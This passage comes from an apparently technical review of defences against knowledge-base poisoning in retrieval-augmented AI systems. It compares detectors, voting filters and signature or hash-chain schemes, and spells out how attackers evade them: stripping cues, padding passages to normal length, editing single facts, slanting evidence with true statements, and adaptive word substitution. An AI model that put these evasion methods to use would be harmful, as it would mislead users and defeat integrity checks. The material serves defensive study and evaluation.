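An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power can achieve an advantage above τ. A perfectly hidden attack would have τ = 0.

The defender picks the set with the more uneven attention. Its accuracy averaged 78% on attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system, an advantage of 0.28 over random guessing. Accuracy in individual tests ranged from 41% to 99%.

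The game is easier than filtering because an ordinary filter has no clean set to compare against. A marketplace that keeps old versions of its records could approximate the game by running the same question on the old and new text. Choudhary and colleagues did not test this, and their attacker can add passages but not modify existing ones.

Their analysis also assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are corrupted, that the clean ones agree, and that at least two of them support the correct answer. If only one clean passage contains the answer, it may receive so much of the model's attention that the filter removes it. The filter relies on the attack pushing a particular answer, so it may not detect text that changes only the style of a reply. The defender needs access to attention weights, but can get them from an open model if the one being defended is closed.

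The team tested the filter with one poisoned passage in ten, on 100 questions per set. The results below are for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, with false passages from PoisonedRAG.

| | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Attention filter | 64% | 56.8% | 8.6% |

The filter reduced attack success by almost two thirds but lowered accuracy by eight percentage points when there was no attack. It removed at least one passage from 24% of clean sets, on average over two models and three question sets. Choudhary and colleagues accept this false-positive rate because losing one clean passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. With product data, that passage may be the only source of the answer.

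They also optimised poisoned passages to produce the false answer without receiving much of the model's attention. These adaptive attacks succeeded in 22% of cases on average and 35% at most, but each setting covered only 20 questions. The attacker needed access to the model, the question and the clean passages, and the optimisation took about five hours per question in the slowest setting, so a seller is unlikely to do this for one listing.

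### Searching again

Wei and colleagues' ShieldRAG uses the first set of retrieved documents to decide what to search for next. It scores each document by how many words it shares with the question, and drops those that score unusually low or high. The language model produces a candidate answer from each remaining document. It then writes a new query to investigate each candidate, and the system searches again, excluding the documents that produced the candidates. Finally, the model extracts well-supported facts from the new documents, writes down relevant information from its training, and uses both to answer the question.

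For the rack, ShieldRAG would search for evidence about both 15 kg and 45 kg. The second search could find a manual or a review that was not in the first five results, but it could also find more poisoned text. In one test on Natural Questions with five poisoned documents per question, the second search returned at least one of them for 58% of questions, and for 96% without the rule that excludes the original documents.

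The team also tested whether an attacker could get poisoned documents past the word filter by rewriting them. In each attempt, GPT-4o rewrote the body of one existing document but kept its title and identifier. GPT-4o had access to the document's current score and the filter's limits. The test used 100 HotpotQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B, and five poisoned documents per question.

| Rewriting attempts per question | Poisoned documents that passed the first filter, average | Attack success | Correct answers |
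|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 22% | 53% |
| 5 | 1.89 | 25% | 51% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 27% | 51% |

One rewrite raised attack success by two percentage points, which is less than the variation between three runs without rewriting (17% to 20%). Ten attempts at rewriting had a clearer effect.

The test resembles an in-place edit because only the body of an existing document changed. But that document was already poisoned and the attacker could rewrite all of the text, so the results do not show how ShieldRAG would handle a few changed words in an unpoisoned record. The attacker also could not see the final answers, whereas a seller testing a live system could.

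Much of ShieldRAG's success may come from the language model's memory. With five poisoned documents per question, written with a mix of three attack methods, ShieldRAG answered 57% to 90% of questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set. In six of the nine combinations, however, the same model did better with no documents. In one printed example, the question is how many seasons the TV series *The O.C.* had. The documents from the second search did not contain the answer, and two of them were about pepper spray, but the model answered "four" from memory.

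A language model is much less likely to have memorised the weight limit of one shop's bicycle rack. ShieldRAG would then depend on its second search, which finds nothing useful if no other document gives the limit. ShieldRAG is also the slowest of the defences that Wei and colleagues compared, averaging nine language model calls per question and taking nearly five times as long as an undefended system.

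### Updates, slanted text and divided claims

Defences that compare documents can remove a genuine update as if it were an attack. Suppose the manufacturer finds a weak weld and lowers the rack's limit from 15 kg to 12 kg. The first page with the new limit contradicts the four older pages, so a vote or a contradiction graph removes it. The attention filter may remove it too, if the model uses the new number and no other page supports it. A contradiction check, including the one in Patil's RAGShield, can't distinguish a correction from a false edit by disagreement alone. It also needs data on when each page changed or which source has the authority to set the limit.

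Slanted text may not contradict any other document, in which case contradiction graphs don't remove it. One page can truthfully describe a rack as light and easy to fit, while another truthfully warns that it scratches the frame. If a seller adds several pages about the rack's advantages, the graph keeps all of these pages, and the answer may become more favourable even though every statement is true.

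*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies this with real arguments about controversial issues. The researchers added documents from one side until these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic. All four language models shifted their stance towards that side, and the shift grew with the share of added documents. The researchers propose balancing the evidence as a defence, since the added documents can pass a fact check. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) also concerns manipulating a model's opinions by selecting which true statements it receives.

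An attacker can also divide a false claim among several texts. In the attack from *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, each question had five poisoned documents, and each document devoted about a fifth of its text to supporting the false answer. The researchers tested 108 combinations of question set, search method, database setup and language model, and estimated the average effect of each choice:

| Change | Effect on attack success, in percentage points |
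|---|---|
| Retrieving five documents instead of two | +7.6 |
| Adding a clean second copy of the database | −8.4 |
| Poisoning both databases instead of one | +11.0 |

Retrieving more documents does not necessarily make a voting system safer, because it can bring in more pieces of this attack along with more unpoisoned evidence. Adding a second database helped only if the attacker could not poison it too.

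The study did not test any defence that compares documents, so how its attack would affect them is uncertain. ReliabilityRAG would drop a text that only hints at the false answer if the model replied "I don't know" to it, but would count the text as a vote if it led the model to the false answer, however mild its wording. Clustering might miss the five texts because they support the claim in different ways. The attention filter might miss them too, since no single text has to dominate the answer.

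### Product descriptions and rankings

Metadata often cannbe compared with other documents, because a seller's description may be the only source for a product's materials, warranty or country of origin. When only one page is relevant, neither a contradiction graph nor the keyword version of RobustRAG can filter out a false claim on it. The graph has no edges, so the defence keeps the page. RobustRAG finds no keyword that occurs more than once and, by design, falls back on using all the keywords.

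Comparison is more promising when several shops sell the same product. A marketplace could match their listings by product code and compare the stated weights or dimensions. But if the shops all copy one data feed, a false number in that feed would appear in every listing, and a majority vote would accept it.

Rankings are a harder case because they have no agreed correct answer. If a shopper asks which bicycle rack to buy, the language model may recommend a different rack for each page it reads. An NLI model might treat all these recommendations as contradicting one another. Each consistent group would then contain only one page, and ReliabilityRAG would break the tie by choosing the top-ranked page. A seller who had edited a listing to rank first would therefore control the whole answer.

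If the NLI model treated the recommendations as compatible, all the pages would remain, including the edited one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours the highest-ranked documents when there is no consistent majority. They suggest that a future version could present several views or ask the user to clarify the question.

These defences have even less information to use on an ordinary results page, because the system writes no answer. The descriptions of two racks can list capacities of 15 kg and 45 kg without contradicting each other, and neither description shows which rack should rank first.

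## What detectors miss when obvious cues are removed

A detector can do well in a test because all the poisoned texts share a feature that an attacker could easily leave out. Kumar and Sahaym found two such features in the texts that researchers often use to test RAG defences. They removed each feature, kept the false claim, and retested ten defences. Some detectors that had caught every poisoned text then missed most of them. In the test that most resembled a careful edit, Kumar and Sahaym's own detector did little better than chance.

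### Two cues in the test texts

PoisonedRAG, the attack behind many of these tests, copies the target question word for word in front of the text that supports the false answer. The released code joins the two parts, but the released data files contain only the supporting text. Two teams can therefore both report results on PoisonedRAG after testing different texts.

The other cue is length. In a medical collection, the poisoned passages had a median length of 42 words, shorter than at least 95% of the clean texts. A detector that only counted words caught all of the poisoned passages with no false alarms.

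Kumar and Sahaym measure these cues with two numbers, neither of which requires running a detector. Containment is the share of poisoned texts that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Length overlap is the share of poisoned texts whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean texts.

| Collection | Documents | Containment | Length overlap |
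|---|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 24,295 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial | 24,991 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal | 33,530 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The legal collection is a special case because the researchers cut its contracts into chunks of exactly 150 words, so a text of any other length stands out.

These cues were common in their survey of 21 published evaluations. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the question, and five others had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length. In one of those five, the clean texts had exactly 100 words and the poisoned ones 119 to 162, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two used poison without the question, and there was too little published information to classify the other six. Three tested poison without the copied question, but they reported only attack success and are among the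 12 already mentioned that gave no false-positive rate.

The researchers propose that high containment or low length overlap predicts near-perfect detection scores. This fits their four collections, but that is a small sample. The prediction was in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of collection, attack and defence. Containment and length overlap are useful for identifying an easy benchmark, but not for choosing a defence.

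### Deleting the copied question

Each collection had 100 target questions. The researchers used 40 to train their own detector, 20 to set thresholds and 40 for testing. The search returned ten passages per question, without a re-ranker. PoisonedRAG supplied the poison for Natural Questions, which makes those results the most informative. The researchers generated the poison for the other collections from published templates.

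Deleting only the copied question left 93% of the poisoned passages in the search results. The next table shows the effect on detection.

| Defence | Missed, with question | False positives, with question | Missed, without | False positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 93.0% | 16.4% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
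| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Contradiction graph | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
| Researchers' own detector | 1.5% | 1.0% | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| Check for the question only | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's performance fell the most among the published defences. Its AUROC dropped from 0.953 to 0.758, meaning its scores separated poisoned from clean passages less well. Even with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 79.6% of the poisoned ones. The copied question had probably supplied much of the query similarity that RAGuard checks for.

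The contradiction graph did badly with or without the question. In the original test, it removed only 6.5% of the poisoned passages but 45.8% of the clean ones. On the other three collections, it missed 79% to 100% of the poison and flagged 19% to 53% of the clean text. These results are weak evidence against ReliabilityRAG as published, for two reasons. The attack inserted five passages per question, so about half of the ten results were poisoned, and the guarantees that Shen and colleagues proved hold only when less than half are. The re-implementation also appears to compare whole passages, while the original compares short answers drawn from them. Still, the results show that the attacker's passages can form the largest consistent group.

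The researchers' own detector kept an AUROC of 0.990 on Natural Questions. They attribute this to the length of the poisoned passages, which had a median of 28 words in a collection where many texts are much longer. Length alone still gave an AUROC of 0.864.

All the published defences in this table are re-implementations, and small coding mistakes can change the results greatly. In an earlier draft, a faulty version of DRS flagged 94.5% of the clean medical passages, compared with 3.5% after the correction. The collections are also small, with 21,000 to 34,000 documents where other studies use millions. A passage without the copied question would probably be harder to retrieve from a larger collection.

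### Matching the length

On the medical collection, deleting the question raised the miss rate of the researchers' detector by less than one percentage point, because it could still identify the poisoned passages by their length. The researchers therefore kept the question and padded the passages to a normal length. One version used sentences from clean documents, and another used the same sentences with their words shuffled. The shuffled version has the same length and vocabulary but makes no sense, so comparing the two separates the effect of length from the effect of adding coherent prose.

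| Defence | Missed, no padding | Missed, clean sentences | Missed, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Researchers' own detector | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

Perplexity and RAGuard failed against the clean sentences because fluent text diluted their scores. Shuffling the words made the passages easy to catch again. The researchers had presented perplexity's failure as their main result in an earlier draft, but withdrew that claim after running this control.

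TrustRAG and the researchers' detector failed with both kinds of padding. The detector had learned to classify short texts as poisoned, so it classified longer ones as safe. With shuffled padding, its AUROC was still 0.953, but the share of inserted poison that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%.

The pattern was reversed in the financial collection, where deleting the question raised the detector's miss rate by 42 percentage points and matching the length raised it by about one point. Researchers who remove only one cue can easily mistake the detector's reliance on the other for an understanding of the content.

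### A real passage with one fact changed

An edit to an existing record usually has neither cue. For example, a seller can change a bicycle rack's weight limit from 15 kg to 45 kg without copying a shopper's question into the listing or changing its length.

Kumar and Sahaym came closest to this case with a test they call mimicry. They took a real passage on the subject, changed only the target fact, and matched the passage's length to that of the clean texts. They then recomputed the embeddings and reran the search. An attack counted as successful only if the search returned the passage, the false claim was still intact, and the detector let it through. The next table gives the results for their own detector. The last column is the product of the first two.

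| Collection | Passages still retrieved | Missed, of those retrieved | Retrieved and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 86.2% | 94.8% | 82% |
| Medical | 95.8% | 100% | 96% |
| Legal | 75.7% | 49.7% | 38% |

On Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.518, close to chance. The high retrieval rates matter as much as the miss rates. When the researchers removed both cues from the template-based medical poison, the detector also missed every retrieved passage, but the search returned only 18% of the poisoned passages, so most of the attack failed before it reached the detector. An attacker who starts from a real passage can avoid both cues and still get the poisoned version retrieved, because the passage already fits the subject.

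Legal text was the exception, in that the detector caught about half of the retrieved passages. The fixed chunks may explain this result. In another test on the same collection, padding made the poisoned texts longer than the clean ones, which introduced length as a new cue.

The near-chance result applies to one detector, which was trained on poison with the usual cues but not on edits of this kind. Other detectors may do better, as GuardAgent did on the often clumsy edits to product titles. But any detector is limited in what it can learn from one text. A page that gives the rack's limit as 45 kg may have the same wording whether or not the rack can hold that much.

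The study does not report how many words changed or how similar each passage was to its source, so the size of the edits is uncertain. Its definition is that only the target fact changes, but elsewhere it describes mimicry as removing the question and stock phrases and then matching the length. The altered passages entered the collection as new documents, not in-place edits, so the originals could remain beside them.

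### Misplaced thresholds and lost signals

Some of these failures are much easier to repair than others. In the padded medical test with shuffled words, most poisoned passages still scored higher than most clean ones, but nearly all had dropped below the threshold. The researchers call this calibration collapse. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 5% of clean passages would have cut the miss rate from 98.6% to 32.1%.

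That figure depends on the defender finding the right threshold. A more realistic repair is to set a new threshold using the scores of clean passages outside the test. In the version padded with clean sentences, this reduced misses from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised false positives by about 1.5 percentage points.

Removing text length from the detector's inputs worked better, reducing misses from 98.6% to 20.4% with the same padding. However, the detector was relying on the copied question, which was still in the passages, and had not learned to recognise false content. When the researchers removed both cues, every version of the detector they tried missed at least 99% of the poison.

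In that last case, the detector's scores no longer separated poisoned texts from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.503, close to chance, and resetting the threshold lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 percentage points. If poisoned and clean texts have the same spread of scores, a threshold that catches 70% of the poisoned texts also flags about 70% of the clean ones. The mimicry result on Natural Questions is a failure of this kind. The defender then needs new evidence, such as the earlier version of the text or an independent record of the fact.

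Benchmarks with strong cues are also poorly suited to choosing a threshold, because the cues push scores towards 0 or 1, with little in between. In 12 of 26 test conditions, three rules for setting the threshold led to the same decision on every passage.

### Several poisoned passages or one

Some defences still worked well without the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender, rather than re-implementations, on the original PoisonedRAG passages. In one test, each filter received five clean and five poisoned passages per question, and in the other, only the five highest-ranked passages.

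| Filter and passages received | Poison removed, with question | Poison removed, without |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, all ten | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| RAGDefender, all ten | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% | 59.6% |

TrustRAG also removed 8% to 12% of the clean passages. It removed poisoned passages at a high rate because both filters look for similar passages, and PoisonedRAG inserts five similar ones for each question. Deleting the question does not remove that similarity. The high removal rate can be misleading. With the question in place, all of the top five passages were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the language model with no passages for 84.

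A single edited listing lacks this cue, a weakness already seen in Wei and colleagues' tests of TrustRAG. Detectors that look for unusual search scores can have the opposite weakness. Dahal and Xiong set one to flag a nominal 1% of clean results. When one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, it intercepted 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer. When all five were poisoned, it intercepted none, because there were no clean passages for the poisoned ones to stand out from. The result with one passage is encouraging for defences against lone attackers, but a small edit may not produce such an unusual score.

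### Attackers who know the defence

Kumar and Sahaym ran an adaptive test of their own detector by replacing individual words in mimicry passages on Natural Questions. After each attempt, the attacker learned only whether the detector had accepted the passage. With at most 500 attempts per passage, 97.7% of the retrieved passages got past the detector, and the search still returned 87%.

The researchers then gave the same passages to the other defences without adapting them further.

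| Defence | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% |
| Duplicate filter | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| RAGuard | 89.7% | 11.5% |
| Contradiction graph | 69.0% | 35.4% |
| RAGDefender | 36.8% | 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 6.9% | 48.7% |

An attacker who adapted to each defence separately would probably do better. TrustRAG missed few poisoned passages, but it flagged nearly half of the clean ones. The study's miss rates from before the adaptation are labelled as being for passages without the copied question, but they look more like its other results for passages with the question. RAGuard's earlier miss rate, for example, is 16.2%, compared with 19.1% with the question and 76.3% without it in the main test. It is therefore uncertain how much the adaptation increased the miss rates.

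Attackers may need far less effort than this. *TriShieldRAG* combines a filter for new documents, trust-based reordering of search results, and a vote among three language models from different companies. On the full Natural Questions collection of 2.68 million passages, it reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the copied question from the poisoned documents and gave each one a plausible title. The filter accepted all 500, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it.

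Leaving out the question reduced the attack's success rate against the undefended system from 79% to 56%. But once the filter had failed, the later layers did not make up for it. All three language models read the same passages, so the same poison could mislead all of them, and even a unanimous vote did not indicate a correct answer. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 while attack success approached 99%.

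### The 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested 13 attacks and seven defences on a wider range of data, using five public question sets and ten enlarged versions of them. Each set had 100 target questions for each type of attack. The main system passed the top five texts to GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

The table shows attack success on Natural Questions for three of the attacks. CorruptRAG-AK is designed to make each poisoned text effective by itself, and the prompt-injection attack inserts an instruction to give the false answer.

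| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AK | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 89% | 94% |
| Length of the embedding vector | 61% | 89% | 94% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 42% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% |

Checking perplexity or vector length made almost no difference. The PoisonedRAG texts still contained the copied question, but neither method tests for it. InstructRAG has the model explain how the texts support its answer, and AstuteRAG combines the texts with the model's own knowledge. Both helped more against injected instructions than against PoisonedRAG's false passages.

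At least one of the benchmark's detection figures is wrong. For CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions, the benchmark lists perplexity detection with a miss rate of 0%, a false-positive rate of 0% and an accuracy of 14%. A detector with no misses and no false positives would be 100% accurate. The miss rate is probably the wrong figure, since the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

TrustRAG was the strongest defence, but it also removed a lot of clean text. Its false-positive rate reached 50% on MS MARCO. According to the system's logs, the first stage often deleted all five retrieved texts when none was poisoned.

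TrustRAG's harm to accuracy is clearest in the enlarged collections. In the largest version of Natural Questions, the researchers added 30 texts supporting the correct answer to each target question. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the undefended system then answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for TrustRAG. One likely reason is that the added texts all began with the target question, so they resembled one another in the same way that PoisonedRAG's passages do. The added texts reduced attack success against the undefended system from 62% to 3%, but the researchers had written them for the questions under attack, which a real defender would not know in advance.

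Defences can also produce new wrong answers. Dahal and Xiong checked by hand 40 HotpotQA replies in which the attacker's answer had appeared or disappeared after they added TrustRAG. TrustRAG had prevented 16 real attack successes and introduced six. A simpler defence, which told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, increased the number of replies endorsing the false answer from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA, and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

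### What the error rates mean at scale

The earlier marketplace example assumed that one edit in 100 was poisoned. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that only 100 of 100,000 daily edits are poisoned. A detector that misses 30% of the poisoned edits and wrongly flags 5% of the others raises 70 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 72 is correct. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 169 hours a day.

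RAGuard would do worse without the copied question. With a miss rate of 76.3% and a false-positive rate of 6.1%, it would raise about 24 correct alarms and 6,094 false ones, so about one alarm in 260 would be correct. This comparison is rough because those rates come from retrieved passages, not edits.

For half of the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 70 malicious edits, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.07%. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Kumar and Sahaym set several of their thresholds using at most 200 clean passages. If a detector raises no false alarms on 200 clean passages, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 1,500 false alarms a day. To rule out a rate above 0.07%, the marketplace would need to test about 4,300 clean edits without a false alarm.

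A second check on the flagged edits would reduce the work. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 49 correct alarms and about 250 false ones, so roughly one in six would be correct. Independence is hard to achieve, as the failure of TriShieldRAG's layers shows. A second model reading the same edited text may make the same mistake, so the second check should use evidence that the edit did not change.

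## Signatures, hashes and version histories

A record made before an edit can reveal the edit, provided the editor cannot rewrite the record too. A content hash shows whether a text has changed since someone stored the hash, a signature shows whose key signed it, and a version history shows its earlier versions, but none of them shows whether the text is true.

### From text to signature

Suppose a manufacturer publishes the description "Steel bicycle rack, carries 15 kg" and wants shops to be able to verify it. The procedure has five steps:

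1. A program normalises the text, which means putting it into one standard form. The letter é, for example, can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on screen. Without a standard form, this harmless difference would look like tampering.
2. The program computes a content hash, usually with a function called SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits. Changing 15 to 45 gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.
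3. The manufacturer uses a private key to sign the hash together with its own name and the time.
4. When the description arrives, the shop normalises and hashes it again and checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. A match shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text (origin) and that it has not changed since (integrity).
5. The shop stores the hash and later recomputes it from the text in its index. A mismatch means that the stored text has changed since it arrived.

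These steps do not establish the order in which versions were issued. The signed time is only the manufacturer's claim, and the signature on an old description remains valid. If the manufacturer lowers the limit from 15 kg to 12 kg, someone could resubmit the old version and it would pass step 4. To know which version is current, the shop needs version numbers or a version history.

The hash does not cover anything the normaliser removes. If it removed punctuation, "1.5 kg" and "15 kg" would have the same hash. The system should also index the normalised text. Otherwise, the language model may receive hidden characters that the hash does not cover. The programs that create and check the hashes must normalise text in the same way. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared stored hashes with the current descriptions in a registry of AI tools and found 781 apparent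 changes. Of these, 34 were false alarms, because one program had stripped whitespace before hashing and the other had not.

An intruder who alters only a text's stored embedding leaves the text's hash unchanged. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes a signed record with separate hashes of the text and the embedding, plus the name of the embedding model. A later check can then detect a change to either the text or the embedding.

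### RAGShield

Patil's RAGShield applies this procedure to RAG systems that answer questions about taxes and benefits. Each document arrives with an attestation that lists its hash h, its source s, the time t, the source's trust level and the signing key. The signature is

σ = Ed25519(private key, h ‖ s ‖ t),

where Ed25519 is a widely used signature method and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The trust level is outside the signed part. Anyone who can edit a stored attestation could therefore raise the level without invalidating the signature, unless the system works out the level from the source each time.

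Before hashing, RAGShield removes invisible characters and hidden layers of text. It blocks a document that loses more than 20% of its length this way and flags one that loses more than 5%.

To catch insiders with valid keys, RAGShield runs three more checks on new documents, all based on embeddings:

- The contradiction check flags a document whose similarity to an existing authoritative document is between 0.55 and 0.92, on the reasoning that such a document covers the same subject but makes different claims.
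- The corroboration check flags a document if too few existing ones have a similarity of at least 0.75 to it.
- The outlier check flags a document whose similarity to the average embedding of its topic is below 0.70.

Patil tested the system on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 queries. The table gives attack success as a share of the queries. The last row comes from a separate test in which an insider changed existing records.

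| Attack | Documents | No defence | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider, forged signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider, valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Text hidden in a file | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider edits existing records | 20 | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

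In the last test, the insider changed a single number in each of 20 passages, such as the year 1788 to 1789. The average similarity between the old and new versions was 0.9964. RAGShield detected none of the edits because it does not run its insider checks on existing records. The attack succeeded on 35 of the 200 queries (17.5%). For the other 165, the search presumably did not return an altered passage.

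The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Patil simulated the signatures with HMAC, in which one shared secret both creates and checks the codes, so anyone able to check a code could also forge one. The program rejects unsigned documents by rule, so the result for them was almost certain in advance. The experiment did not test stolen keys or key-management mistakes. One results table also lists 40 documents as blocked by the signature layer, although the three groups it covers contain only 33.

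Patil also simulated the rival defences. Against the simulated RobustRAG, each attack succeeded on at most one query in 200, so the test barely separates it from RAGShield. The simulated RAGDefender did little better than no defence, with attacks succeeding on 7.5% to 12.5% of queries.

The reported false-positive rate of 0% is the least informative figure because Patil describes ordinary queries but no honest new documents, and the existing passages skip the insider checks. A system that flagged every new document would have got the same zeros. Patil also varied the corroboration threshold from 0.55 to 0.90 and the outlier threshold from 0.50 to 0.90, and neither error rate changed. Patil attributes this stability to overlap between the checks, but flagging every new document would also produce it.

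### A partly signed collection

Few collections will have a signature on every document, so Patil offers a bound for the mixed case. If a share p of the documents has valid attestations and the attacker cannot forge signatures, then

attack success ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without the defence.

The bound does not follow from the proof. Patil argues that the attacker can place poisoned documents only among the unsigned ones, and then assumes that attack success shrinks in proportion to the number of unsigned documents. But a search returns the best matches, not a random sample, and a single poisoned document may be among them however large the rest of the collection is.

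Suppose a collection has 10,000 pages and all but one are signed. The unsigned page is the only one about the bicycle rack, and someone poisoned it before the signing began. If the attack on questions about the rack succeeds 80% of the time without a defence, the bound puts the success rate with signatures at no more than 0.008%. The true rate is still 80%, because signing the other 9,999 pages does not change the search result.

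Patil's introduction cites an attack in which ten passages, 0.04% of a collection, achieved a retrieval rate of 98.2%. If those ten had been the only unsigned passages, the formula would have put the limit below 0.04%. Another of Patil's experiments also suggests that the formula's limit is too low. With 10% of the existing documents poisoned in advance, attack success against RAGShield was 12.9%, about as high as with no defence. Treating that 10% as the unsigned share would give a limit of about 1.3%. The experiment is not a direct test of the limit, since it measured the checks on new documents instead of signatures, and the collection had only about 225 documents.

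The proportional bound would hold on average if each query depended on one randomly chosen document and the attacker could not choose which documents to poison, but attackers do choose them.

If every document needs a valid signature, an outsider without a signing key cannot add documents. But if an organisation meets this requirement by signing its whole backlog at once, it will also sign any poisoned documents already there.

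### A one-number change and the similarity band

Patil also reports that the contradiction check catches edits as small as a change from $15,000 to $15,500. This is hard to explain given the thresholds. An edited passage with a similarity of 0.9964 to its original is well above the band's upper limit of 0.92, so the check would not flag it. Removing the exemption for existing records would not change this. Raising the limit to 0.999 would bring the edit into the band, but it would also bring in many corrected spellings.

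The edited passage could still fall into the band when the system compares it with a different document on the same subject, but the original usually would too. If the original has a similarity of 0.70 to that document, the geometry restricts the edited version to between 0.64 and 0.76, and the check flags everything in that range. Such a flag shows that two documents share a subject, not that one of them has a wrong number.

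The other two checks are no better suited to the task. If the original is still in the collection, it counts as corroboration for the altered copy. The copy is also about as close to the topic's average as the original is. The reported successes probably came about because the attack documents were new and on a familiar subject.

Patil proposes three remedies for in-place edits, all untested: pinning the hash of every record when the system goes live (storing it as the reference for the approved version), periodically comparing records with authoritative sources, and requiring a new attestation for every change. Pinned hashes would have exposed all 20 edits, provided the insider could not replace the hashes as well. Patil estimates that the computation needs only about 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, or ten minutes and 37 megabytes for 100,000 documents. The larger obstacle is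 that most government documents have no signing infrastructure, though the Government Publishing Office does sign the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

A pinned hash covers one version. To protect a whole history, a system can link the versions so that each new hash depends on all the earlier ones. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe an open specification that does this for document collections used by AI agents. The chain hash of version n is

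Cₙ = SHA-256(Cₙ₋₁ : Hₙ : n : editorₙ : timeₙ),

where Hₙ is the hash of the version's content and a fixed starting text takes the place of C₀. Suppose the rack's description has three versions and someone secretly changes the weight limit in version 2. Its content no longer matches H₂. Correcting H₂ changes C₂, which in turn changes C₃. A verifier who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at version 2. The same happens if someone changes an editor's name, backdates an edit or swaps two versions.

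Separate chains do not show which versions of different documents were current at the same time. ContextNest therefore adds a checkpoint whenever anyone publishes a document. The checkpoint lists the current version and chain hash of every published document, and its own hash depends on the checkpoint before it. An investigator can use it to reconstruct the whole collection as it was at that point. To save space, the software stores every tenth version in full and only the changes for the versions in between.

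Sulpovar and colleagues say that ContextNest does not stop tampering by an authorised writer, leaks of confidential text, attacks that make the storage unavailable, or a reviewer approving misinformation. They also acknowledge that someone with write access can change both the content and the hashes, but argue that the broken chain would remain as evidence.

That is true only if the attacker leaves the later hashes unchanged. Computing SHA-256 requires no secret, so an attacker who can write to the whole store could change version 2 and then recompute every later chain hash and checkpoint, producing a consistent but false history. ContextNest can rebuild a lost checkpoint log from the document histories, and an attacker could do the same with altered ones. To detect this, someone must either keep a recent checkpoint hash where the attacker cannot change it, for example with an outside auditor,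 or sign the checkpoints with a key the attacker lacks.

No one has measured tamper detection yet. Sulpovar and colleagues have scheduled a test with six kinds of tampering and expect to detect five of them every time by construction. They give no expected rate for the sixth, a coordinated edit that keeps two related histories consistent.

They did test whether outdated versions mislead a language model, using 30 questions on which an archived document contradicted the current one. Selecting current documents by tag gave 29 correct answers. A keyword search that included the archive gave 28, and the same search without the archive gave 27. Since removing the outdated text did not help the keyword search, differences of one or two questions are probably noise. However, one answer clearly came from an archived standard. Sulpovar also has a financial interest in PromptOwl, the company that develops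 the software.

ContextNest's approval rule is more relevant to small edits by insiders. In its governed mode, nobody may publish their own edit, so an insider who changes 15 kg to 45 kg needs a second person to approve it. The default mode has no such rule and approves new documents automatically. Even in governed mode, the rule stops a bad edit only if the reviewer notices the changed number.

### Content credentials for plain text

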